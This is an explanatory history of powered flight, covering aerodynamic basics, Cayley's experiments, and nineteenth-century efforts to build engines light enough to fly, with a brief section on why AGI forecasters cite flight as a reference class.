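# How long heavier-than-air flight took, from Cayley to the Wright brothers

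## What a flying machine must do, and why forecasters study its history

A heavier-than-air machine weighs more than the air it displaces, so it stays up only while air moving past its wings or rotors pushes it upward. A balloon floats because the gas inside it is lighter than the air around it. Balloons carried people from 1783, but aeroplanes took much longer. George Cayley, an English landowner, sketched a fixed-wing machine in 1799. The brothers Wilbur and Orville Wright, of Dayton, Ohio, made the first powered and controlled flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. In between, experimenters in Europe and America worked on engines, wings, gliders and steering, mostly without success, and writers still disagree about which of these held flight back.

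### The four forces

Four forces act on an aeroplane in the air. Weight pulls it towards the centre of the Earth. Lift is the air force at right angles to the direction of flight, and most of it comes from the wings. Drag is the resistance of the air, which acts backwards along the flight path, and thrust is the force from a propeller or jet that drives the machine forward. In level flight at a steady speed the four balance in pairs:

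lift = weight

thrust = drag

An aeroplane's wings hold it up, while its engines push it forwards. NASA's *Four Forces on an Airplane* gives the example of an airliner that weighs a million pounds and has engines with a total thrust of 200,000 pounds, a fifth of its weight. An inventor with good wings could therefore hope to fly with an engine far too weak to lift the machine straight off the ground.

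How much a wing lifts depends on its area, its shape, its speed through the air and its angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In modern notation,

L = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area, and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that experimenters measure for each wing shape at each angle. Speed enters as a square, so modest changes in it matter a great deal. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, remarked that a wind of 30 miles per hour has more than twice the lifting power of a wind of 21. The formula agrees: (30/21)² is 2.04.

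Lift has to equal weight at every speed, so the pilot makes up for low speed with a larger angle of attack. Diagrams in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Performance* show the same aeroplane flying level with its wing steeply inclined when slow and nearly flat when fast. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls, meaning that the air stops following its surface, lift falls and drag rises. A machine with too little wing, or too little power to keep its speed up, has to fly close to that angle.

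A wing's lift also depends on its shape. A gently arched wing lifts more than a flat plate at the same small angle. The curvature from front to back is called camber, and early builders stated it as a fraction. In a wing with a camber of 1 in 12, the arch rises by one twelfth of the distance from the front edge to the back edge. Builders had to find the best depth by measurement, and the Wrights went from about 1 in 22 on their 1900 glider to 1 in 12 on the next.

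### How much engine a wing needs

Designers sum up the performance of a wing, or a whole machine, by its lift-to-drag ratio, the pounds of weight it carries for each pound of air resistance. The Wrights measured this ratio in 1900 by flying their glider on a rope like a kite. The glider carried 52 pounds and pulled horizontally with a force of 8.5 pounds, a ratio of about 6. Culick (2003) calls that figure low in *The Wright Brothers*, an engineer's study of their flight tests.

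The ratio also gives the slope of a glide. NASA's *Lift to Drag Ratio* shows that lift divided by drag equals the distance a glider covers divided by the height it loses, so a machine with a ratio of 6 comes down one foot for every six it travels. The sand hill where the Wrights glided in 1900 fell at that rate, a slope of 9.5 degrees. Their glider picked up speed as it flew down parallel to the sand, and Wright inferred that it could have held a flatter path. Its ratio was therefore somewhat better than 6 with a man aboard and an airspeed of 25 or 30 miles per hour.

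For powered flight the ratio fixes the drag, and the drag fixes the engine:

drag = weight ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

engine power = drag × speed ÷ propeller efficiency

Propeller efficiency is the share of the engine's power that ends up pushing the machine forward. The rest goes into stirring the air.

A hypothetical flying machine has a mass of 300 kg, pilot included, a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 and a speed of 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour). Its weight is about 2,940 newtons, so its drag is about 490 newtons. Overcoming that drag at 15 metres per second takes about 7.4 kilowatts. If the propeller is 70% efficient, the engine must supply about 10.5 kilowatts, or 14 horsepower, just to stay level. Climbing at even one metre per second would take nearly 6 horsepower more.

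Now change one thing at a time and leave the weight and speed alone.

| Invented 300 kg machine at 15 m/s | Drag | Engine power for level flight | Total weight carried per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 6, propeller 70% efficient | 490 N | 14.1 hp | 47 lb |
| Ratio 8, propeller 70% efficient | 368 N | 10.6 hp | 63 lb |
| Ratio 6, propeller 80% efficient | 490 N | 12.3 hp | 54 lb |
| Ratio 6, propeller 50% efficient | 490 N | 19.7 hp | 34 lb |

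The last column can be compared directly with real engines, whose lightness is usually measured in pounds per horsepower. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wright's lecture, told the audience that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engines, those in ships, had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Each horsepower in the invented machine carries 47 pounds in all, so a ship's engine of the 1880s could not have kept even its own weight in the air on those wings. By 1901, Chanute said, steam engines were down to 10 pounds per horsepower. At that ratio, the engine would weigh about 140 of the machine's 660 pounds, leaving 520 for everything else.

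So the engine weight at which flight becomes possible depends on the wing and the propeller. Raising the lift-to-drag ratio from 6 to 8 cuts the power required by a quarter, which is equivalent to getting a third more power from an engine of the same weight. A poor propeller loses this kind of gain, and Culick notes that the propellers known at the end of the nineteenth century were well below the efficiency that designers would soon reach. Small savings in drag also matter. The Wrights had the pilot lie flat on the wing, where earlier glider pilots had hung upright, which exposed one square foot of his body to the wind instead of five. They reckoned that this saved half a horsepower, which is equivalent to five pounds of engine at Chanute's figure for 1901.

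Flying more slowly could also reduce the power needed, since power is drag times speed, but it requires a larger wing because lift falls with the square of speed. With a lift coefficient of 0.6, the value Culick assumes for the Wrights' powered machines, the invented aeroplane needs about 36 square metres of wing at 15 metres per second and about 80 at 10 metres per second. The larger wing also adds a good deal of weight and bracing.

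The same arithmetic applies to a glider, except that gravity supplies the power instead of an engine. Gliding at 15 metres per second with a lift-to-drag ratio of 6, the hypothetical machine sinks at about 2.5 metres per second, and its weight of 2,940 newtons, falling at that rate, supplies the same 7.4 kilowatts. An experimenter without an engine could therefore learn a great deal about wings by gliding from a hill. Otto Lilienthal, the German engineer who made some two thousand glides in the 1890s, used gravity as his motor, as Wright put it, though gravity could power him only while he descended.

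### Balance: stability and control

Enough lift and thrust will get a machine off the ground but won't keep it upright. An aeroplane can rotate about its centre of gravity in three ways: pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up and the other down), and yaw (nose left or right). All three affect the flight path. Pitch changes the angle of attack, which changes the lift and speed. Roll tilts the lift to one side, which pulls the aeroplane into a turn.

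A flying machine balances in pitch when its centre of pressure, through which the air force acts, coincides with its centre of gravity, through which the weight acts. If the air force passes ahead of the centre of gravity, the nose goes up, and if it passes behind, the nose goes down. But the centre of pressure moves whenever the angle of attack changes, and every gust changes the angle of attack. On an arched wing below the stall, this movement increases the disturbance. When a gust lifts the nose, the centre of pressure shifts forward and lifts the nose further.

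One remedy is stability, a machine's tendency to return to level flight by itself after a disturbance. A weathervane is stable in this sense because the wind swings it back when something pushes it aside. A suitable tail does something similar for an aeroplane. The other is control, the pilot's power to change or hold the machine's attitude in pitch, roll and yaw, usually by moving surfaces that alter the air forces on different parts of it.

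A machine can have either stability or control without the other. A paper dart can be stable, but nobody can steer it once it has been thrown. A broom balanced upright on the palm is unstable, yet a person can hold it up for minutes by moving the hand. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane was badly unstable, like the broom. Culick and colleagues calculated from wind-tunnel measurements that an error in its pitch doubled in about 0.6 seconds if the pilot did nothing. At that rate, an error of one degree passes 30 degrees in three seconds. A skilled pilot could still fly the aeroplane because its controls were strong and quick enough to stop each error while it was small.

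The distinction matters because most inventors before the Wrights were after stability. Culick describes their machines as essentially large model aeroplanes. The Wrights' account, *The Early History of the Airplane*, says that some experimenters put the centre of gravity far below the wings, expecting the weight to stay at the bottom. Such stability suits a model, which has to fly straight through calm air without a pilot. A person aboard wants to turn, land in a chosen place and recover from gusts. Too much stability can make this harder, since the forces that return the machine to its old attitude also oppose a pilot trying to change it.

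### Three problems at once

Wright divided the difficulties into three classes: building wings that would sustain the machine, generating and applying the power to drive it, and balancing and steering it in the air. He thought that by 1901 the first two were to a certain extent solved, and that solving the third would bring the age of flying machines. He had a stake in this view, since he and his brother were working on balance and steering. Culick, writing a century later, largely agrees with him. But *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), in which the economics blog Marginal Revolution discusses a survey of inventions by the writer Brian Potter, emphasizes the engine instead. It takes the late 1880s as the earliest feasible date for powered flight because sufficiently light engines appeared only around 1880.

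The two views can be reconciled fairly easily because the three problems were linked. In the invented machine, every 10 kg of added engine takes about half a horsepower to carry and requires more wing, which adds weight and drag. More wing also makes the machine harder to control. Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, and his glider had 151 square feet of wing. The gliders of Chanute and of the English engineer Percy Pilcher were about the same size. The invented machine needs roughly 380 square feet. When the Wrights built a glider of 308 square feet in 1901, nobody had thought so large a machine controllable. They hoped to manage it only because their controls moved the machine's surfaces instead of the pilot's weight. An experimenter who had adequately solved any two of the three problems could still fail, sometimes fatally. The Wrights complained of predecessors who had mounted costly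 machinery on "wings which no one knew how to manage".

### Why forecasters cite flight

People who forecast when a new technology will arrive often start with a reference class, a set of past cases they judge similar enough to the new one to forecast from. They then look for its base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened across that class. Base rates are available for mathematical conjectures. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* cites a finding that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. Ambitious inventions are harder to count, since few inventors announced their goal long before anyone reached it. Flight is one of the few good cases. People had wanted to fly for centuries, Cayley stated the engineering problem clearly, the Wrights eventually solved it, and birds had shown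 all along that a body heavier than air could fly. The example of birds especially attracts forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do virtually any cognitive task a person can, because the human brain seems to show that such intelligence is possible. Kokotajlo bases his argument in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* on this parallel. Flight also appears in *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the Coefficient Giving study, on a list of research efforts that paid off. The supplement acknowledges that its examples were chosen because they succeeded, so the list cannot show how often such efforts fail. Its entry for flight also runs from "before 1900" to the Moon landing of 1969, so it measures how fast aviation advanced once people could fly, not how long they had to wait.

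## Cayley states the problem, 1799–1857

Most people who tried to fly before Cayley copied birds, whose wings hold them up and drive them forward in the same stroke. Hodgson (1923), in *Biography of Sir George Cayley*, found that people in Cayley's time thought mechanical flight either required flapping wings or was impossible. Balloons did little to change this, because they drifted with the wind and inventors who wanted to steer them fitted oars and wings. Jean-Pierre Blanchard, who had already failed to build a flapping "flying vessel", tried this on a balloon in March 1784. The wings were no use, though Blanchard never admitted it.

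A better hint came from a toy helicopter that two Frenchmen, Launoy and Bienvenu, showed in Paris in 1784. Cayley made his own version in 1796 from two corks, eight feathers and a whalebone bow. As the string unwound, it turned the two sets of feathers in opposite directions, and the toy flew up to the ceiling. Cayley thought this was probably the best arrangement for going straight up, but he wanted speed, which required a different machine.

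### A wing that only lifts

In 1799 he engraved such a machine on a small silver disc. The machine has a fixed wing for lift, a boat-shaped body for the pilot, a cross-shaped tail for steering, and pilot-operated flappers for thrust. Ackroyd (2011), in *Sir George Cayley*, a technical study of the designs, regards this separation of lift from thrust as the invention of the aeroplane. On the back of the disc Cayley drew a triangle of forces, which splits the push of the air on a tilted surface into lift and drag. The disc came to light only in 1925, when a woman sold it to a Scarborough silversmith, but Cayley's notebook from about 1799 contains nearly the same design.

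To size a wing, Cayley had to know how much lift it would produce at a small angle of attack, and the theory of the day predicted very little. Writers after Newton had derived from his analysis of a fluid made of separate particles that the force on a tilted plate varies with the square of the sine of its angle. At 6 degrees the sine is about 0.105 and its square about 0.011, so the force would be only about 1 per cent of that on a plate facing the wind squarely. If the force varies with the sine itself, it is nearly ten times as large, and a wing can be roughly a tenth of the size.

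Cayley tested this in 1804 with a whirling arm, a device that swings a surface round in a circle so that it meets still air at a known speed. Benjamin Robins had used one in the 1740s to study air resistance. Cayley added a hinge that let the arm rise and fall, so that he could measure lift. He fixed a one-foot square of paper to the end, drove the arm with a weight that dropped down the stairwell of his house, Brompton Hall in Yorkshire, and took readings at angles from 3 degrees to about 20. At small angles, the lift was roughly proportional to the sine of the angle. According to Ackroyd, the readings compare well with modern data for square plates.

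In the same notebook entry Cayley described a model glider made from a paper kite of 154 square inches on a rod, with a tail and a movable weight to adjust the balance. It weighed 3.82 ounces and glided steadily at 15 feet per second, descending at an angle of 18 degrees, a lift-to-drag ratio of 3. In 1983 Hugh Jackson, a Manchester engineering student, built a replica that flew at the angle and speed Cayley had recorded. Few of Cayley's other performance figures have been checked so directly.

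### The paper of 1809–10

In 1809, reports reached England that Jacob Degen, a watchmaker in Vienna, had flown with mechanical wings. They left out the hydrogen balloon that carried most of his weight. Cayley believed the reports, and they prompted him to send an essay, *On Aerial Navigation*, to *Nicholson's Journal*, which printed it in three parts between November 1809 and March 1810. He wrote that "the whole problem" was to "make a surface support a given weight" through "the application of power to the resistance of air".

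His mechanics came straight from the disc. He assumed that the air pushes at right angles to the wing. If the wing meets the air at an angle θ, then

lift = force × cos θ

drag = force × sin θ

and since lift equals weight in level flight,

drag = weight × tan θ

The assumption is too simple, because it implies that a wing at zero angle has no drag, but it is adequate for most of the cases he considered.

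Next Cayley used the whirling arm to measure the size of the force. A square foot of surface facing the wind met a resistance of 4 ounces at 11.538 feet per second and 8 ounces at 17.16. Resistance grows with the square of speed, so the two readings imply speeds of 23.1 and 24.3 feet per second for a resistance of one pound. Cayley settled on 23.6. The engineer John Smeaton had reported 21, a figure that still caused the Wrights problems in 1901. At any given speed, Cayley's value gives about a fifth less force than Smeaton's, since (21/23.6)² is 0.79. Cayley still overestimated the force. Ackroyd converts the two results into drag coefficients of about 1.9 for Smeaton and 1.5 for Cayley, compared with a modern value of 1.14.

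For tilted surfaces, Cayley used a French result instead of his own measurements: a surface at 6 degrees meets four tenths of its head-on resistance. (Ackroyd thinks the French had towed model barges through water.) On that basis, a square foot of flat wing carries a pound at 37.3 feet per second. (The journal printed 27.3, evidently by mistake.) A rook, which has about a square foot of surface for each pound of weight, can skim at 34.5 feet per second, slightly slower than the flat surface would need. Cayley credited the hollow of its wing. He suggested that air rising over the front of an arched wing leaves a slight vacuum behind it, while the air underneath is pushed downward as it leaves the rear edge. Ackroyd sees in this the rudiments of the modern account of lift.

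So Cayley allowed one pound per square foot at 35 feet per second and worked an example. Man and machine weigh 200 pounds, and the wing is a sail of 200 square feet. At 6 degrees the drag is 200 × 0.105, or 21 pounds, and a cord that pulls with that force at 35 feet per second will hold the machine in level flight. The power follows:

21 lb × 35 ft/s = 735 foot-pounds per second = 1.34 horsepower

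The weight was plausible. In the third part, Cayley described a wing of 54 square feet, stiffened with diagonal bracing, that weighed eleven pounds. At that rate, 200 square feet of wing would weigh about 41 pounds, leaving 159 of a total 200 pounds for the man and everything else.

### Could his engine have carried a man?

Boulton and Watt's steam engines were far too heavy to fly. Cayley estimated what a lighter engine might weigh, with thin tubes in place of the large boiler. For one horsepower, he allowed 90 to 100 pounds for the engine itself, 25 for burning cinders, 6 for an hour's coal and 32 for water. He called the total of 153 to 163 pounds a rough approximation and thought such an engine would be light enough for flight.

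It was not. In his own example each horsepower carries 150 pounds, so the engine could not quite have held itself up, let alone a wing and a man. Cayley's writings contain several other lift-to-drag ratios, with very different results:

| Source of the lift-to-drag ratio | Ratio | Weight carried per horsepower at 35 ft/s | Left after a 160 lb engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 model glider, as flown | 3 | 47 lb | −113 lb |
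| Full-size glider of 1809, as he recalled it in 1843 | 8 | 126 lb | −34 lb |
| Worked example of 1809 | 9.5 | 150 lb | −10 lb |
| His maxim that a pound of resistance saved supports 30 pounds | 30 | 471 lb | +311 lb |

These figures assume flappers that waste no power. Only the last row leaves anything for a man, and Cayley never recorded a machine that came near it. Even 9.5 was generous for a square sail. The lift he assumed at 6 degrees is more than three times what he had measured for a flat square plate on his whirling arm. His sails were arched, which helped, but such a short, broad wing would still have had to fly at a steeper angle, with more drag. The 1804 glider probably flew this way. Cayley took its angle of attack to be 6 degrees, but a later calculation puts it at about 20.

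He had also left out the drag of everything except the wing. In the third part he allowed a man six square feet of frontal area. By his measurements, a flat surface of that size meets about 13 pounds of resistance at 35 feet per second. A rounded one would meet about 6 pounds, using the ratio he quotes for a sphere. Including this drag raises the pull from 21 pounds to between 27 and 34, and the power to between 1.7 and 2.2 horsepower.

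Cayley was confident because he held that flight required only an engine that gives more power for its weight than animal muscle. He counted one horsepower as the steady labour of six men, and his one-horsepower engine weighed about as much as one man, so it gave roughly six times as much power for its weight. By his own criterion the problem was solved, but his worked example needs 1.34 horsepower, the labour of eight men, to carry one man.

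The criterion is wrong because it relies on Degen's example. Cayley reasoned that if one man can lift himself by his own strength, an engine with the strength of six men and the weight of one can lift itself and five passengers. The inference is valid, but Degen had not lifted himself. Birds make a better premise because they do fly by muscle power. However, Cayley could not yet match their wings, so an engine that outperformed their muscles would not guarantee flight.

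A man can produce much more power for a moment. Cayley reckoned that a 154-pound man, working with his whole body, could raise his own weight 8 feet in a second, which is 2.2 horsepower. J. L. Nayler, of the National Physical Laboratory, remarked in a note to Cayley's *Extracts from the Aeronautical & Miscellaneous Note-Book* (1933) that a man could fly under his own power for only a few seconds.

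### "Perfect steadiness, safety, and steerage"

Cayley wrote in 1809 that he had long since achieved these three things on a considerable scale. In the second part of the paper, he added that only the means of propulsion remained untried.

Cayley's evidence was a glider with 300 square feet of wing. With nobody aboard, it sailed from a hilltop to whichever point on the plain he had set its rudder for. When someone ran forward with it into a light breeze, it often lifted him and carried him several yards. It broke before Cayley could try any propulsion. In 1809 he gave its glide angle as 18 degrees, but in 1843 he gave a slope of 1 in 8, or about 7 degrees. Ackroyd suspects a misprint in the 1809 account.

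The steadiness was real, and Cayley had partly understood its cause. He noticed that an umbrella-shaped parachute swings as it falls, while a paper cone with its point downwards falls steadily. He therefore set the two halves of a wing in a shallow V, an arrangement now called dihedral. Dihedral does resist rolling, but mainly for a reason he missed. A machine that rolls also slides towards its lower wing, so the air meets that wing at a larger angle and the extra lift raises it again.

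Cayley relied on the wing itself for stability in pitch. He thought that the centre of pressure moves back as the nose rises, which would push the nose down again. On the long arched wings of later aeroplanes, it moves forward. But in 2001 another Manchester student, Graham Potter, tested a model of the 1804 wing in a wind tunnel and found that the centre of pressure did move back. Cayley was probably right about his own stubby wings, but his rule would have misled anyone who built better ones. He at first treated the tail as a means of steering and trimming, and did not write that it also gives stability until 1843.

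The claim about steerage is weaker, because a rudder set before launch gives no control in flight. The paper does describe a tail that a pilot could move up, down and sideways, but no means of controlling roll. Cayley had shown that an unmanned glider could fly steadily on a chosen course, and he wrongly concluded that only propulsion was left to solve.

### Engines and passengers

None of Cayley's engines flew. In 1807 he sketched one that ran on gunpowder and described another that ran on heated air. Hodgson reports that the air engine, built at Newcastle, was a failure. The 1809 paper also mentions an engine that burned oil of tar and might weigh only 50 pounds per horsepower, plus 10 to 12 pounds of fuel an hour. That engine would have met the weight requirement in his worked example with some 90 pounds to spare. But Cayley had the details second-hand, and the engine's backers had dropped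 it because it cost eight times as much to run as a steam engine.

Steam disappointed Cayley. In 1837 he put the engine of Goldsworthy Gurney's steam carriage at 200 pounds per horsepower, twice what he had allowed in 1809 for an engine without fuel or water. According to an 1840 press notice reprinted in Grace's Guide, he had "at length succeeded" with an air engine and would prove it with a road carriage, but none of his engines ever drove an aeroplane.

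Cayley worked mainly on airships and flapping machines for three decades after the paper, then returned to fixed wings in 1843. His notebook for 1849 describes a glider with three stacked wings. It lifted a boy of about ten off the ground for several yards going down a hill, and for about the same distance when people towed it by rope into a slight breeze. The notebook is good evidence because Cayley wrote the account at the time and claimed very little.

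The only evidence for the better-known flight of about 1853 is one person's memory. Cayley's granddaughter, Dora Thompson, recalled at about eighty that she had seen a machine carry his coachman at Brompton Dale when she was nine. She said the man climbed out and gave notice because Cayley had hired him to drive, not to fly. No description of the machine survives. The local census of 1851 lists no coachman, so some historians suggest the man was a groom, John Appleby. Popular accounts nevertheless give distances. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley* describes a 900-foot flight that ended in a crash, and The Independent gives a distance of 423 feet and mentions a broken leg.

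A replica has shown that such a flight was possible, though nobody knows whether the coachman's machine looked like it. John Sproule based the replica, made for a television film, on a glider design Cayley published in 1852, and Derek Piggott, an experienced glider pilot, flew it at Brompton in 1973. Ciba-Geigy's *Aerolite glues in Cayley glider replicas* (1974), a brochure from the firm that made the glue, describes three flights. On the last, a car stretched the elastic launching rope and the glider crossed the dale at about 30 feet, then broke its axle and lost its tail on landing.

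### Who read him

After *On Aerial Navigation*, his paper of 1809–10, Cayley wrote for the *Mechanics' Magazine* in 1843 and 1852, so later experimenters could find his work. Monash University's *Sir George Cayley Bt.* reprints an 1892 passage in which Chanute described the feather toy and Cayley's hopes for an aeroplane with a light enough engine, though Chanute cited the wrong issue of *Nicholson's Journal*. In 1909 Wilbur Wright reportedly said that Cayley had taken the science of flying further than anyone before him and almost anyone in the century after. *On Aerial Navigation* was reprinted in 1910.

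Outside this small circle, few people had heard of Cayley. Bulloch complained in *John Bull in the Air* (1925) that the *Dictionary of National Biography* had left him out, and Gibbs-Smith wrote in *Sir George Cayley, Father of Aerial Navigation* (1974) that many historians of applied science had not known of him until fairly recently. Gibbs-Smith also believed that gliders would have improved faster if later builders had paid Cayley more attention. He may be right, but even a careful reader of the paper would have missed some of Cayley's best work, because his lift measurements of 1804 stayed in a notebook at Brompton Hall until Hodgson found it in the 1920s, and were not published until 1933.

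## The search for a light enough engine, 1842–1901

Cayley concluded in 1809 that flight lacked only an engine, and most people who took up the problem after him agreed. Chanute, introducing Wright's lecture in 1901, recalled that engineers who looked into the subject soon concluded that no motor they knew of was light enough to hold up itself and a wing. E. Charles Vivian, in *A History of Aeronautics* (1921), credited the internal-combustion engine, which burns its fuel inside the cylinder, with making flight practical. He suggested that if John Stringfellow had had one in the 1840s, the Wrights' achievement might have come half a century earlier.

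The weights of the engines allow a test of this claim, but inventors often quoted incomplete figures. A steam engine in the narrow sense is a cylinder, a piston and a crank. It also needs a boiler, water and fuel to run, and many quoted weights left out some or all of these.

### Henson's carriage and Stringfellow's models

William Samuel Henson, who worked in the lace trade in Somerset, patented an "aerial steam carriage" in 1842. It was to weigh 3,000 pounds and have 4,500 square feet of wing and 1,500 of tail. Its steam engine would produce 25 to 30 horsepower, so each horsepower had to carry 100 to 120 pounds. The machine would gain speed going down a ramp, and the engine only had to maintain that speed.

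That was optimistic, though not absurd. With so much surface for its weight and a lift coefficient of 0.6, the carriage could have flown at about 18 miles per hour. At that speed, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 and propellers 70% efficient, each horsepower could have carried 87 pounds. But the engine would have been far too heavy. At the 200 pounds per horsepower that Cayley quoted for Gurney's steam carriage, a 30-horsepower engine would have weighed 6,000 pounds, twice as much as the whole machine.

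Henson, Stringfellow and two partners tried to raise money for an Aerial Transit Company, promising subscribers three times their stake. They failed, and Henson and Stringfellow built a model with a 20-foot span instead. According to the Science Museum Group, which has the model's engine, they meant the engine and boiler as prototypes for full-size ones. They tested the model near Chard in 1847, and it sank to the ground after every launch.

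Stringfellow blamed the airframe, whose silk drooped with dew within ten minutes, and called the steam engine the best part. Vivian agreed that the power was ample, because the propellers gave 5 pounds of thrust, which according to later calculations could carry more than three times the model's weight. But the model weighed 25 to 28 pounds, so those calculations assume a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 15. At a ratio of 6, 5 pounds of thrust would carry 30 pounds, and a wet, sagging wing would hardly have reached that ratio. The model probably had too little thrust as well as too little stiffness.

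Stringfellow did better alone with his next model, of 1848, which had a span of 10 feet and weighed between 6½ and 8 pounds, depending on the account. It ran down a sloping wire to gain speed, then left the wire and climbed as steeply as 1 in 7 across a disused lace factory. At Cremorne Gardens in London it covered about 40 yards before a canvas screen stopped it. Some of the climb may have come from the speed gained on the wire, and the Science Museum Group finds no proof that the model could sustain powered flight. Chanute was also sceptical, pointing out in the July 1892 part of *Aeroplanes*, from his serial history *Progress in Flying Machines*, that it could carry water and fuel for only a very brief flight.

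### Counting the whole power plant

In 1868 the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain held an exhibition at the Crystal Palace in London and awarded Stringfellow £100 for the lightest engine in proportion to its power. The National Air and Space Museum's *Stringfellow Steam Engine* lists it at one horsepower for 13 pounds. Taken at face value, that ratio was good enough for the Wrights' airplane, which first flew 35 years later.

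The 13-pound figure almost certainly excludes the boiler. Vivian describes a one-horsepower copper boiler and firebox, weighing about 40 pounds, that Stringfellow designed along with the engine. The engine, boiler and firebox together come to about 53 pounds per horsepower, without water or fuel.

The prize engine is also easy to confuse with a smaller one that Stringfellow showed in a model triplane, though the Science Museum Group treats them as separate engines. The triplane weighed under 12 pounds, including its engine, boiler, water and fuel, and the engine supposedly produced a third of a horsepower. At that power, the entire aeroplane would have weighed less per horsepower than the prize engine with its boiler. Chanute, in a chapter of Jackman and Russell's *Flying Machines*, thought the power figure was an overestimate.

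The weight per horsepower of the century's best steam plant also depends on which parts are counted. Hiram Maxim, the American inventor of the machine gun, built the plant for a giant aeroplane in Kent. In *Artificial and Natural Flight*, Maxim (1908) gives 640 pounds for the two engines, just under 1,000 for the boiler and 600 for the water, with an output of 363 horsepower. That is 1.8 pounds per horsepower for the engines alone, 4.5 with the boiler and 6.2 with the water as well. In a letter of October 1892, which Chanute printed in the November 1893 part of *Aeroplanes*, Maxim had given 8 pounds per horsepower at 300 horsepower. This figure included the engines, boiler, pumps, condenser and circulating water, but not the fuel.

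| Date | Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Boiler included? | Water and fuel included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | Watt-type mill engine | Very roughly 1,000 | Practice varied | No |
| 1852 | Giffard's airship engine | 110 | Yes | Not stated |
| 1868 | Stringfellow's prize engine | 13 | Almost certainly not | No |
| 1868 | The same with its boiler | About 53 | Yes | No |
| 1875 | Moy's model aeroplane | 27 | Yes | Not stated |
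| 1876 | Du Temple's boiler | 39–44 | Boiler only | Not stated |
| 1881 | Mozhaysky's two engines | About 10 | Yes | No |
| About 1886 | Locomotive | 200 | Not stated | Not stated |
| About 1886 | Lightest marine steam engine | 60 | Yes | Not stated |
| 1890 | Lightest gas or petroleum engine | 88 | None needed | Not stated |
| 1890 | Ader's *Éole* | About 7 | Accounts differ | Accounts differ |
| 1892 | Maxim's aeroplane | 8 | Yes, with condenser | Water only |
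| 1893 | Hargrave's model | 10.7 | Yes | Both |
| By 1897 | Langley's model | 7 | Yes | Not stated |
| 1901 | Lightest steam engines | 10 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 1901 | Light petrol engines | 12.5–15 | None needed | Not stated |

The figures for about 1886 and for 1901 come from Chanute's introduction to Wright's lecture. Engines built for flight became lighter sooner than ordinary ones. In 1890 the lightest steam engines in regular use still weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but in 1875 the English engineer Thomas Moy had already built one for flight that weighed less than 30. Kokotajlo's graph of engine power against weight also shows engines becoming lighter for their power.

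### How engines lost weight

The power of a piston engine depends on four quantities:

power = average pressure × piston area × length of stroke × working strokes per minute

Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure, so they needed very large cylinders. Maxim's ran at 320 pounds per square inch, and their high-pressure pistons were only about five inches across (20 square inches).

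High pressure makes a large boiler dangerous as well as heavy, because the bursting force grows with the boiler's diameter. Builders therefore replaced the drum of hot water with many narrow tubes, as Cayley had proposed. The main tubes in Maxim's boiler were copper, three-eighths of an inch across, with walls a fiftieth of an inch thick. He heated one in a white-hot furnace, and it held until the steam reached 1,650 pounds per square inch.

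A steam engine that blows its exhaust into the air also uses 20 to 25 pounds of water per horsepower every hour. At full power, Maxim's 600 pounds of water would have lasted less than five minutes. A condenser turns the steam back into water, but earlier experiments had suggested that an air-cooled one would weigh 50 to 150 pounds per horsepower. Maxim found that thin copper tubes, shaped like small wings and set in the air behind the propellers, could recover their own weight in water every five minutes. At that rate, a condenser adds only about 2 pounds per horsepower.

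An internal combustion engine needs no boiler. Nikolaus Otto built his four-stroke engine in Germany in 1876, but it was a heavy, slow machine for workshops. In the mid-1880s, Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach developed a small petrol engine that ran at about 600 revolutions per minute, several times as fast as Otto's. More working strokes per minute meant more power from an engine of the same weight, and car makers had good reason to develop the design further.

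Maxim compared oil and steam engines in 1894. A very good steam engine burned a pound and a half of petroleum per horsepower each hour, while many oil engines burned less than a pound. An oil engine's cooling water also carried off only a seventh as much heat as a steam engine's exhaust. He had found electricity hopeless, since no manufacturer could supply a motor weighing less than 150 pounds that would sustain one horsepower.

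### Machines built around their engines

Félix du Temple, a French naval officer, patented an aeroplane in 1857 with a propeller in front and wheels on folding legs. He allowed 6 horsepower for a machine weighing a ton, or about 370 pounds per horsepower. He and his brother Louis then tried high-pressure steam, a hot-air engine and finally the light boiler of 1876. Their full-size machine, finished at Brest in 1874, measured 40 feet across, weighed about 160 pounds and cost more than $6,000. No reliable figure for its power survives.

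For the August 1892 part of *Aeroplanes*, Chanute searched French and English publications and found no description of a trial, only a remark by the balloonist Gaston Tissandier that persistent efforts had brought no practical results. Later writers say the machine left the ground. A. Andrews mentions a take-off at Brest in a passage from *The Flying Machine* that appears on flyingmachines.ru. If the take-off was in 1874, the machine did not have the boiler that the brothers patented two years later.

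Alexander Mozhaysky, a Russian naval officer, bought two steam engines from a London firm in 1881, one of 20 horsepower and one of 10. With their boiler they weighed about 310 pounds, only about 15% of his aeroplane's total weight of roughly 2,000 pounds. Around 1884, near St Petersburg, the aeroplane ran down a sloping track with a mechanic aboard, may have left the ground for a moment, and came down on one wing. Each horsepower had to carry nearly 70 pounds, which was too much for short, broad wings with high drag. Mozhaysky was planning more powerful engines when he died in 1890.

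Clément Ader, a French electrical engineer, came closer. His bat-winged *Éole* weighed about 650 pounds with its pilot and had a 20-horsepower steam engine, so each horsepower had to lift only about 33 pounds. On 9 October 1890 it apparently rose a few inches and travelled about 50 metres, but Ader had no effective way to control it in the air. The French War Ministry then paid for a larger machine, the *Avion III*, which weighed about 880 pounds and had two engines of 20 to 30 horsepower each. In October 1897 it ran on a circular track at Satory, near Versailles. On the second day of trials a gust pushed it off the track and Ader cut the steam. The machine was wrecked, and the ministry stopped funding the work.

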